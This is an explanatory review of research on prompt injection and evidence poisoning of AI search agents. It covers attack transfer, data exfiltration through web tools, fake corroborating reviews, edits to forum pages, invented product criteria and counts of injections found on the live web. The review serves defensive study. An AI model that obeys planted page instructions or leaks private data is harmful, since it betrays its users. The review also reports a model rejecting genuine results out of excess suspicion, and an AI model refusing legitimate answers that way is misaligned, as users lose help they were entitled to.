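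Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks written for one model work on others by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time against Sonnet 4.5.

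Because of this asymmetry, a strong model can do well on a test built from old attacks without having faced many attacks written to beat it. Most of the 2,679 attacks in this set came from less resistant models. The reused attacks had a success rate of 2.5% against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Against Kimi K2, the rate was 30% when the model could reason at length before acting and 35% when it could not. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the comparison covers a single model. The organizers had switched reasoning off for most of the others.

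Some attacks worked in many scenarios with almost no changes. A group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several developers. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the cause is a weakness in how developers commonly train models to follow instructions. They also sorted the attempts into 27 general strategies, none of which worked reliably. The most successful, imitating text from a source the model would trust, worked 4.3% of the time, against an average of 3.2%. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models confuse who is speaking, but the low success rate shows that such confusion often fails to achieve the attacker's whole goal.

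### When the agent also reads private files

A hijacked agent can give its user a bad recommendation even if it has no access to private data, and if it can open company documents, it can also leak them. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a small agent system with access to company documents to test how readily models would leak them.

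The researchers' agent could fetch text from websites and search an internal knowledge base that held a secret about a fictional project. A user asked it to summarize a blog post, which contained part of an encyclopedia article on artificial intelligence and a planted instruction. To follow the instruction, the agent had to look up the secret, which the summary did not require, and send it to the researchers' server. It could send the secret with the same tool it used to read web pages. The researchers counted the attack as successful only if the secret reached their server.

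The researchers wrote the instruction in 89 ways and made 12 versions of each, including the unaltered one. They ran each of the resulting 1,068 attacks once on each of 28 models. They sent the agent straight to the hostile page, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would retrieve that page on its own. No filter or permission check stood between the model and the outside server.

Grok 4, from xAI, leaked the secret in 72.4% of the attacks. The next most vulnerable model, Inception's Mercury, did so in 29.1%, and six models never did. Size explained little of this, as some of the models with published sizes show:

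| Model | Parameters (billions) | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 10.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 685 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 8 | 0.3% |

The larger Qwen3 model was more than three times as vulnerable as the smaller one, but in the Llama 4 and gpt-oss pairs the larger model was less vulnerable. Models from the same developer were usually about as vulnerable as each other. Rall and colleagues attribute the low vulnerability of OpenAI's models to training on conflicts between instructions of different priority.

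But a rate of zero can have two causes, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. A model may have ignored the instructions because they came from a web page, or it may have been unable to complete a task with several steps. Some of the altered versions clearly failed for the second reason. For example, one used an encoding that, as far as Rall and colleagues could tell, none of the models could read. The unaltered texts worked best overall, with a success rate of a little over 12%. Several of the most effective had been public since 2023, which suggests that many developers had not trained their models on known attacks.

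Grok 4's result is hard to reconcile with its result in the competition, where it ranked close to OpenAI's models and behind only Anthropic's when Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks. The two tests differ in their software, their attack texts and whether the attack had to stay out of the final answer, and any of these differences might explain the gap. A model's rank in one test does not reliably predict its rank in another.

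Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* points out that the user in this experiment would have noticed nothing. Nobody had broken into the system or misconfigured it, and each tool did what its developer intended. The leak required the agent to have private data, hostile text and a way to send something out, all in the same task. Removing any one of them would have prevented it, which is why OpenAI advises searching the public web and private records in separate requests. The same combination exists in commercial products. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without any action by the user.

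### Figures for recent models

The models in these studies are now several generations old. The main evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model before release. The reported injection results have improved quickly, but they depend so heavily on the test conditions that a percentage means little without them.

OpenAI's figures come largely from an automated attacker described in its *GPT-Red* (2026). The company trained one model to find weaknesses in others, partly because its latest models had already reached the ceiling on commonly used tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models against this kind of attacker, so the result partly reflects practice on similar attacks.

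The same document includes results from a harder, external test. Gray Swan supplied 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, tools and graphical interfaces, and estimated how often at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts at a scenario. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's rates of 0.21% and 8.5% are compatible, but the larger number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only 3.1% of the time. The selected attacks must therefore have been more effective against Astra than the automated ones, or the scenarios must have been harder to defend.

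Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, published in its February 2026 system card and reported by VentureBeat, vary even more with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface and could reason at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them.

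Here too, repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate, but more slowly than the rate for a single attempt would suggest. With an independent 17.8% chance each time, an attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts. It actually took 200, so the successes must have clustered, with attacks working almost immediately in some scenarios and failing nearly every time in others.

The results were different two months later. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives an attack success rate of 0.43% for a single attempt on a graphical interface. The test closest to a search agent's work used 148 web-browsing environments. Attackers breached one of them with Mythos Preview when safeguards were off and none when they were on. With Opus 4.6, attackers had breached 80.41%, or 119 of the 148. On a separate benchmark that allowed 100 attempts, 4.8%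 of attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview without extended reasoning and 6.1% with it, so reasoning gave no extra protection in this case.

| Model | Setting | How the test counts success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | At least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
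| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks, safeguards on | At least once in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | At least once in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Graphical interface | One attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Web browsing, safeguards off | Share of 148 environments breached | 0.68% |

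Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection, and OpenAI followed with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

The gains vary among a company's models. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, withstood 97.13% of indirect attacks. The other 2.87% succeeded, almost 14 times Astra's rate. The GPT-5.6 models had been close together. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Their abilities would not predict this order, since Sol scored highest of the three on OpenAI's health benchmarks and Luna lowest on most of them.

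Planted text remains harder for all of these models to resist than a user's direct attempts to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against direct attempts about 0.05% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol about 0.01%. TechRepublic notes that these percentages come from OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the probability of a breach in actual use.

In another test described in the Astra card, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information, promise favors or approve access that nobody had authorized. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood 96% of the automated attacks, followed these instructions in 52% of the runs. Astra followed them in none, though it engaged with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke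 this behavior, so the 52% rate does not estimate how often it would happen elsewhere. But a model with an average failure rate of 3.77% can still follow a stranger's instructions more than half the time in some situations.

There are fewer comparable figures for Google's current Gemini 4 models. Gemini 3 Pro's 16% in the reused competition attacks was a large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newest evidence suggests that the trend has continued. PromptArmor says that its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, is the only benchmark known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its claim also implies that no other known benchmark had recorded one against that model.

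## Misleading pages that contain no instructions

A search agent has to rely on what it reads. Someone who asks which air purifier is best doesn't know the answer, and the model may lack the information too, because companies release new machines and change prices after its training ends. If a page contains a false claim that a purifier is quiet and cheap to run, an agent working normally may repeat it, even though the page contains no instruction.

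*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that made up a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and seeded the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials. Several commercial chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

Poor sources can also change an agent's answers when nobody is attacking. Dong and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google search. Its answer changed in 46 cases. The researchers read these and found that search had mostly made the model more accepting of risky treatments, often because the search had returned anecdotal blogs.

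False evidence can influence a search agent more often than a command does. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) promoted products to Google's Gemini 3 Flash through text that a browser would not display. The model recommended the product in 1 of 44 cases (2.3%) when the hidden text was a command to the agent, and in 8 of 44 (18.2%) when it presented false evidence instead. These counts are small, but the average across 13 models differed in the same direction (0.3% for commands and 2.4% for false evidence).

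### Guardrail bypass or error of judgment?

A false noise figure gets past most of the guardrails described earlier because the user's request is harmless and the page gives no command. The agent makes the same mistake as a shopper who trusts a fake review. Chen and colleagues distinguish the "instruction layer", where most safety training operates, from the "evidence layer" that these attacks target.

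Some false claims lead to answers that the developer's rules forbid. One question in Dong and colleagues' tests asks for a homemade pesticide recipe. If a page supplies a dangerous recipe and the agent passes it on, it has given unsafe advice to someone who asked in good faith, and any output filter meant to catch such advice has failed. Developers also warn agents about unreliable sources and screen search results for such sources. An attacker who writes a page to get past those measures is bypassing a guardrail.

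The failure is fundamentally an error of judgment. It is also a guardrail failure when the answer breaks a safety rule or when the developer had a measure against bad sources. This limits how a developer can fix it, because an agent told never to obey web pages can still be useful, but one told never to believe them would have nothing to report.

### One unreliable page among real results

Dong and colleagues built the *SAFESEARCH* benchmark to measure how often a single bad page changes an agent's answer. It has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. The prompt injection pages contain instructions, while the others mostly influence the agent through the claims they make. Every user question is harmless.

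For each case, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a question, a bad outcome, guidelines for a web page that might cause that outcome, and a checklist for judging the answer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the page and later applied the checklist. The researchers kept a case only if Qwen3-8B gave an unsafe answer with the page and a safe one without it.

The agent's first search returned five real Google results followed by the misleading page. Any later searches returned only real results, which gave the agent a chance to correct itself. Every agent received the same page for a given case, so the pages were not tailored to particular models. The researchers ran each case three times, for 900 answers per combination of model and scaffold. They tested 17 models both with a fixed search step and with search as an optional tool, but only five with the deep research scaffold.

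| Model | Fixed search step | Search as an optional tool | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | not tested |

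*Attack success rate: the share of answers that showed the bad outcome.*

Without the bad page, agents gave the bad answer only 0.81% of the time on average, so the page caused nearly all of these failures. The automated judge seems reliable. Two of the researchers graded 200 answers, and the judge's grades matched one researcher's in 96% of cases and the other's in 98%.

The benchmark tests agents only on cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the success rate of about nine in ten on GPT-4.1-mini does not apply to misleading pages in general. The researchers discarded the cases that failed to mislead Qwen3-8B, which were about 69% of the advertising drafts and 93% of the injection drafts. Other choices made the test easier for the agents. For example, the researchers did not ask for persuasive pages, and the success rate rose notably when they did in a side experiment.

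The scaffold made a large difference. For the five models tested in all three scaffolds, the average rate was 68.6% with a fixed search step, 56.8% with an optional tool and 38.9% with deep research. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to follow-up searches, which let an agent compare sources and rely less on any one of them. GPT-5-mini, however, was more than three times as vulnerable with deep research as with the optional tool. This may be because a model that can choose whether to search sometimes answers from memory and never sees the bad page.

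Deep research helped much more against instructions than against false claims. Among the same five models, the average success rate for prompt injection fell from 68.2% with a fixed search step to 10.5% with deep research, while the rate for misinformation fell from 80.4% to 57.1%. A command in a page may well get lost between the separate steps of deep research, whereas a summary is likely to preserve a false fact. Across all 17 models, prompt injection also had a lower average success rate than misinformation, at 55.3% against 72.9% with a fixed search step and 45.5% against 61.4% with the optional tool.

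Users would have had little reason to suspect anything. A model rated how helpful each answer would seem to a user. For agents with the optional tool, the average rating was 92.2 out of 100 when they had received the bad page and 91.4 when they had not.

Dong and colleagues ran the main tests in September 2025 and added the two Claude 4.5 models in November. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since moved on to GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the Claude 5 models, so all nine commercial models in the benchmark are out of date. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and the Qwen3 models also have successors. Even in 2025, the newest models did far better than those released a few months earlier, so the 90.5% figure is a poor guide to current products. Studies from 2026 are a better guide, and they still find high rates for some models.

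### Recognizing a bad source and still using it

Dong and colleagues added a reminder to the agent's instructions that some websites might be unreliable, but it had little effect. They then had GPT-4.1-mini inspect each search result and remove the unreliable ones before the agent saw them. This filter caught only 44.2% of the bad pages, but it cut the attack success rate by about half in the two agents they tested.

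The filter was GPT-4.1-mini, which had the worst result in the benchmark. It could often identify a bad page when that was its only task, but it usually accepted such pages when answering a question. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap". The gap explains only part of the problem, because the model failed to recognize more than half of the pages even when asked. They also found that most of the pages it did catch were rather crude, so a more careful attacker would probably get more pages past the filter.

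*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a wider gap. It tested six open-source configurations of deep research agents with and without one misleading document among their sources. The agents never adopted the false conclusion without the document, but they did so 54.7% of the time on average when it was present. Yet models with search access classified every document as misleading when their task was to check it, so the necessary evidence was available online and models could find it.

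A checker has to judge the page itself, so it looks for reasons to doubt it. An agent comparing purifiers can finish its task without judging whether a given page is honest. In a long run, it may also write its report from notes that record what a page claimed but not how doubtful the page looked. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* concludes that agents need to check and correct sources throughout the research, including in their intermediate notes and the final synthesis.

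*DRNOISE* (2026) describes another way the gap can arise. In this benchmark, the agent can work out the correct answer from records in a closed collection, but the collection also contains pages that state a wrong answer directly. These pages reduced the accuracy of an agent running on GPT-5.4 by 48 percentage points. Agents that adopted a false answer tended to search for less time and read fewer of the records. The authors use the term "verification inertia" for agents not consistently checking an attractive answer once they have found it.

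Whether more reasoning helps is less clear. Dong and colleagues found no clear benefit from raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning from 842 runs. The attack succeeded in 15% of runs where the summary included a discussion of the sources' credibility, and in 35% of runs where it did not. But warnings about the planted page in the model's reasoning did not reliably keep the false claim out of the answer. The attack succeeded in 19% of runs with such a warning, compared with 14% of the others. These are only correlations, and the harder cases may have prompted more warnings.

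Bi and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, which is a larger change, and found that reasoning clearly helped. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B recommended a fake product in 50.3% of runs with reasoning off and 34.2% with it on. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the rate fell from 47.8% to 38.1%.

### When several sources agree

An agent that finds one page praising a purifier and four criticizing it has good reason to discount the praise. This is why follow-up searches help against a single bad page, and probably why Dong and colleagues saw attacks succeed more often when the scaffold returned fewer results. But this reasoning depends on the sources having reached their conclusions independently.

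A search agent sees three websites whether three testers reviewed a purifier independently or one seller wrote all three reviews. Suppose an honest tester has a 10% chance of wrongly ranking the purifier first. The chance that three independent testers all make this mistake is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, so their agreement is strong evidence. If one seller wrote all three reviews, they agree whenever the seller chooses to lie, so the second and third reviews add no evidence.

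Chen and colleagues tested how agents respond to such agreement. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages that promoted a chosen product or service. They made the agent's first search always return the planted pages, so the results apply to attackers whose pages already rank well in search.

Across the 13 models, a single source that looked authoritative succeeded in 14.2% of cases. Three sources that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%, and three sources that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source left the rate about the same, and the position of the pages in the results had no significant effect. The model was apparently responding to the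 number of distinct sources, which is reasonable when they are actually independent.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* found no consistent increase from adding more than one misleading document. If the extra documents did not look like separate confirmation, this result may be compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, who also found that repetition had no effect.

Overall success rates in the study ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. These rates count only outright recommendations. When the attack's sources cited one another, 15% of failed attacks still moved the answer noticeably toward the attacker's claim.

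The two most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages might be coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, and the researchers suggest that it relied on what it already knew. A further test on "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, showed the weakness of each approach. Three planted sources recommended a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten scenarios and printed the command to install it, perhaps because it had no prior knowledge of the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten fakes, but it also failed to give a useful answer in any of the ten scenarios when all the search results were genuine. In eight of them, it dismissed a real agent platform or its skills. A low attack success rate can therefore come partly from excessive suspicion.

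Bi and colleagues kept the number of misleading pages constant and varied how well supported the false claim looked. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, combines 72,039 real web pages with 770 planted pages that promote invented brands. At level 1, the planted pages only assert the claim. At level 2, they work it into an ordinary guide or review. At level 3, they add apparent support such as ratings, certifications and user reports. Ten models answered the same 120 questions at each level, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading. Bi and colleagues counted how often an agent recommended the invented brand after a planted page naming it had turned up in the run.

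The average was about 43% at level 1, 48% at level 2 and 51% at level 3. The agents' ability to recognize the bad evidence fell much more steeply than the average rose, from 1.02 at level 1 to 0.33 at level 3, as scored by a judging model on a scale from 0 to 2. Bi and colleagues call this decline the "corroboration trap". It describes the average but not every model. Kimi K3, for instance, recommended the fake brand slightly less often at level 3 than at level 1.

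They also tested a prompt that warned agents about manipulated pages. With this warning, the average rates were 29%, 36% and 39%. The benefit was larger than Dong and colleagues had found from their reminder a year earlier, but it varied widely between models. At level 1, the warning cut Kimi K3's rate from 37.5% to 10.9% but left GPT-5.6 Sol's at 33.3%. All ten models also gave somewhat less useful answers with the warning.

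The benchmark recorded whether agents searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not planted. Agents made this check in only about 2% of exposed runs with the standard prompt and about 17% with the warning. The rate with the warning barely changed between levels, so less frequent checking does not explain why agents did worse at level 3.

With the warning prompt, only 23 runs first accepted the fake brand and then checked it, and about 17 of those ended without recommending it. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself, but their data fit a slightly different reading, that agents rarely checked after accepting the claim but usually corrected themselves when they did. This reading is tentative because there were so few such runs.

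The researchers also used Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B to compare an agent that could search repeatedly with one that received the top pages from a single search. The searching agent recommended fewer fake brands, even on questions where both had seen planted pages, but it was not clearly better at recognizing bad evidence. It may have recommended fewer because it read more genuine pages, in which case searching would help less on topics where genuine pages are scarce.

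### Small edits to pages that agents often read

Attackers can add content to existing pages instead of publishing new ones. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) describe WARP, an attack that uses only the access any member of the public has, such as commenting on a forum thread or editing a wiki (level C2 in Luo and colleagues' scheme).

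The attack works because deep research agents, despite running many searches, often retrieve the same pages for different questions on a topic. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. Someone who adds text to such a page can reach many users without knowing what any of them asked.

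To measure the effect, the researchers intercepted the agents' search results and added a short sentence promoting an invented product or business to one frequently retrieved page per topic. They changed nothing on the live web. The altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. (The paper's abstract describes the second range as the share of reports that cite the text, but its detailed results show that it is the share of exposed runs with a mention.)

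These figures multiply, just as the conditions for a successful injection do. The agent Co-STORM retrieved the text in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the invented product or business in 50.6% of those, which is about 31% of all reports (0.606 × 0.506). Retrieval limited the attack about as much as the agent's judgment did.

The topic also mattered. Agents often mentioned an invented roadside assistance service but were much less likely to mention an invented cryptocurrency, even when they cited the page promoting it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about risky, poorly studied supplements, an edit to one page led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound about 10% of the time.

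All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now a very old model, so current systems may be more resistant. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial products without putting false content on the public web, which they considered unethical, so they only counted the products' citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's product, so opportunities for this attack probably vary widely between companies.

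### Changing the criteria for a good product

The attacks described so far make false claims about a product, and honest reviews can contradict them. In a November 2026 experiment, Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call agenda seeding, which avoids this conflict by changing how the agent compares products.

One experiment used a small offline web covering 20 kinds of consumer product, with five invented models of each. One model led on three of the four usual criteria, so the correct recommendation was clear. The target, the model the attacker wanted the agent to recommend, was third best. The planted pages introduced a made-up measure of quality, described it as important but often overlooked, and reported that the target scored well on it. For portable power stations, the measure was a fictitious index of stability under changing loads. No page gave the agent an instruction or called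 the target the best product overall.

For comparison, the researchers used the same number of pages to promote the target directly, with and without an added instruction to AI readers. The full experiment, including tests of defenses, took 3,520 runs. The main results combine data from Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.

| Planted pages | Target chosen, many honest pages available | Target chosen, few honest pages available |
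|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Direct promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Direct promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% |
| New criterion | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but agreed with the honest pages, which were the majority. By contrast, no honest page disputed the importance of the new criterion, because no honest reviewer had heard of the index it was based on. At least 96% of the reports mentioned the index.

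Models sometimes mentioned the criterion without relying on it. DeepSeek's model included it in every report but chose the target in only 2.5% of runs with many honest pages and 7.5% of runs with few. Qwen's model chose the target in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively. Luo and colleagues infer that spotting a sales pitch and judging whether a criterion deserves any weight are separate abilities.

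These percentages come from a simulation and do not estimate how often the attack would work on a commercial product. The simulation had at most 18 honest pages per product type, all written by one model, and its search engine was much simpler than Google. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, a feature that improved resistance in Bi and colleagues' tests.

The attack exploits a behavior that is often useful. For instance, the purifier agent took a new criterion, the cost of replacement filters, from a single page, and its answer improved as a result. An agent that rejected every unfamiliar criterion would lose this kind of advice.

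Luo and colleagues tested defenses against an attack that uses such pages. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 20% of runs, averaged over the Qwen and DeepSeek models. A filter for injected instructions left the rate at 20%, because the pages contained none. A rule that discarded follow-up searches too far from the user's question also left it at 20%, because a search about a product's stability looks relevant. A prompt to verify claims across sources cut the rate to 8.8%. However, with this prompt and no attack, the agents chose the best product in 86.2% of runs instead of 100%, mostly because they declined to name a winner.

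The researchers' own defense tracked whether a concept came from only one website and told the agent not to let such a concept decide the result. This preserved the agents' accuracy when there was no attack and lowered the attack's success rate to 15%. When a second planted site mentioned the same criterion, the defense had almost no effect. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time with the defense and 18.8% without it.

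## Hostile pages found on the public web

Most of the attacks described so far took place on test systems and used text that researchers had written. One search found text addressed to AI readers on more than 11,000 real web pages. Researchers have also demonstrated a few dozen attacks on named commercial products in their own tests. Confirmed harm to users is much rarer. Four companies that looked for such attacks in 2026 found hostile pages or criminal tools, but none identified a user who had lost money or data.

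### A search through 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted injections on real pages. Their sample was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, taken from earlier research and security reports, with variations in wording.

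The search produced 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping and inspecting the matches, the researchers kept 12,075 that work as instructions to an AI system, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers by scanning the internet directly, added 3,312 more, for a total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

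Only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers asked the other two services only for pages that contained the phrases. In Common Crawl, about one address in 124,000 held an injection. An agent that read 100 random pages from Common Crawl would have a 0.08% chance of reading at least one injection. Real agents read search results instead, so their risk could be lower or higher. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but shopping sites and job listings had higher rates even among popular sites.

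Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They could not find instructions in images, on social networks that require a login, or in text that a site sends only to AI agents. They report that 99% of the injections they found tell the model to abandon its task, but the phrases they searched for included many such commands, so the search could easily have missed polite injections, or deceptive ones of the kind OpenAI finds most effective. The count also excludes misleading pages that contain no instructions.

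Only 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common one, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times, and another appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, outsiders who post material such as job adverts placed 17.6%, and comments and other user contributions made up 1.8%. Attacks like WARP, which add text to other people's pages, therefore have few known counterparts on the live web.

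About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers. Most of these were in parts of the page or server response that browsers never display. The researchers loaded the live pages in January 2026 to check which of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements a person would see. They found that 2,703 were concealed, 236 were visible, 1,583 had disappeared, and the rest were on pages that would not load.

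An injection may be invisible without any bad intent, since a notice meant for crawlers doesn't need to appear on a screen. Hiding an injection can also keep it from reaching an agent. About half of all the injections were in technical fields that accompany a page, and an agent that reads only the page's extracted text would never receive them.

### Jokes, protests, advertisements and crimes

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by what their authors seemed to want.

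| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

*One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.*

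The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like protest against scraping, the automated copying of websites, often to train AI models. Crawlers and scrapers are the main targets. One text combines the request for random numbers with a notice that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Another jokingly asks AI systems to stream a song several billion times instead of absorbing it.

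Attempts to expose automated visitors are defensive too. Some job adverts tell AI systems to begin the application with a phrase that reveals a machine wrote it. The employer only wants to screen applications, but this is still an indirect prompt injection as defined earlier, because the applicant's assistant does something the applicant never asked for.

Promotional injections usually target AI search and summary tools, so they matter most to people using search agents. They include 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Promotion and theft together account for at most one in ten injections. Not all of the 13 theft attempts are clearly criminal. One is an instruction to email out the model's prompt data along with a limerick about cheese.

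Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. The search found pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, a small number of malicious texts, and what Google calls helpful guidance, such as a request that AI summaries include relevant context, which many users would welcome. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the growth may have started from a very small number. Most of the malicious texts looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* is more alarming, describing the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

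*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page tells AI systems that review advertisements to approve it, so that the scam can pass an advertising platform's filter and reach human shoppers. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad reviewer.

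Unit 42 also ranks each injection from low to critical severity based on its author's intent, because defenders can rarely tell which injections succeed. A command to delete someone's files is critical even if no agent obeys it. The article opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not follow them, so a simple search for text addressed to AI readers could count the article too.

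### Why counting pages does not count successful attacks

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the texts on 13 models. They put each text in four page formats and asked the models to summarize the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for the two closed commercial models, one of which was GPT-5.4.

Models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its code, which contains signs that the instructions are hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Another 654 runs ended in errors, which the researchers attribute to pages too long for some of the models, so part of the apparent resistance was a failure to read the page.

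Attacks happen when agents read pages, and nobody has counted the readings, so multiplying 11,722 pages by 1.6% to get about 190 successful attacks would be meaningless. If 10,000 agents open one well-ranked page and 1% of them obey, the attack succeeds 100 times, while 10,000 obscure pages that no agent opens produce no successful attacks. The number of pages affects only the first of the four conditions set out earlier, that the agent's search retrieves the instruction, and a page's rank may matter more even for that condition.

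Success also means different things for different injected texts. The models in this experiment only wrote summaries, so obeying an injection usually spoiled the summary and did no further damage. An injected instruction to send money can succeed only if the agent is able to make payments.

### Pages that ask agents to pay

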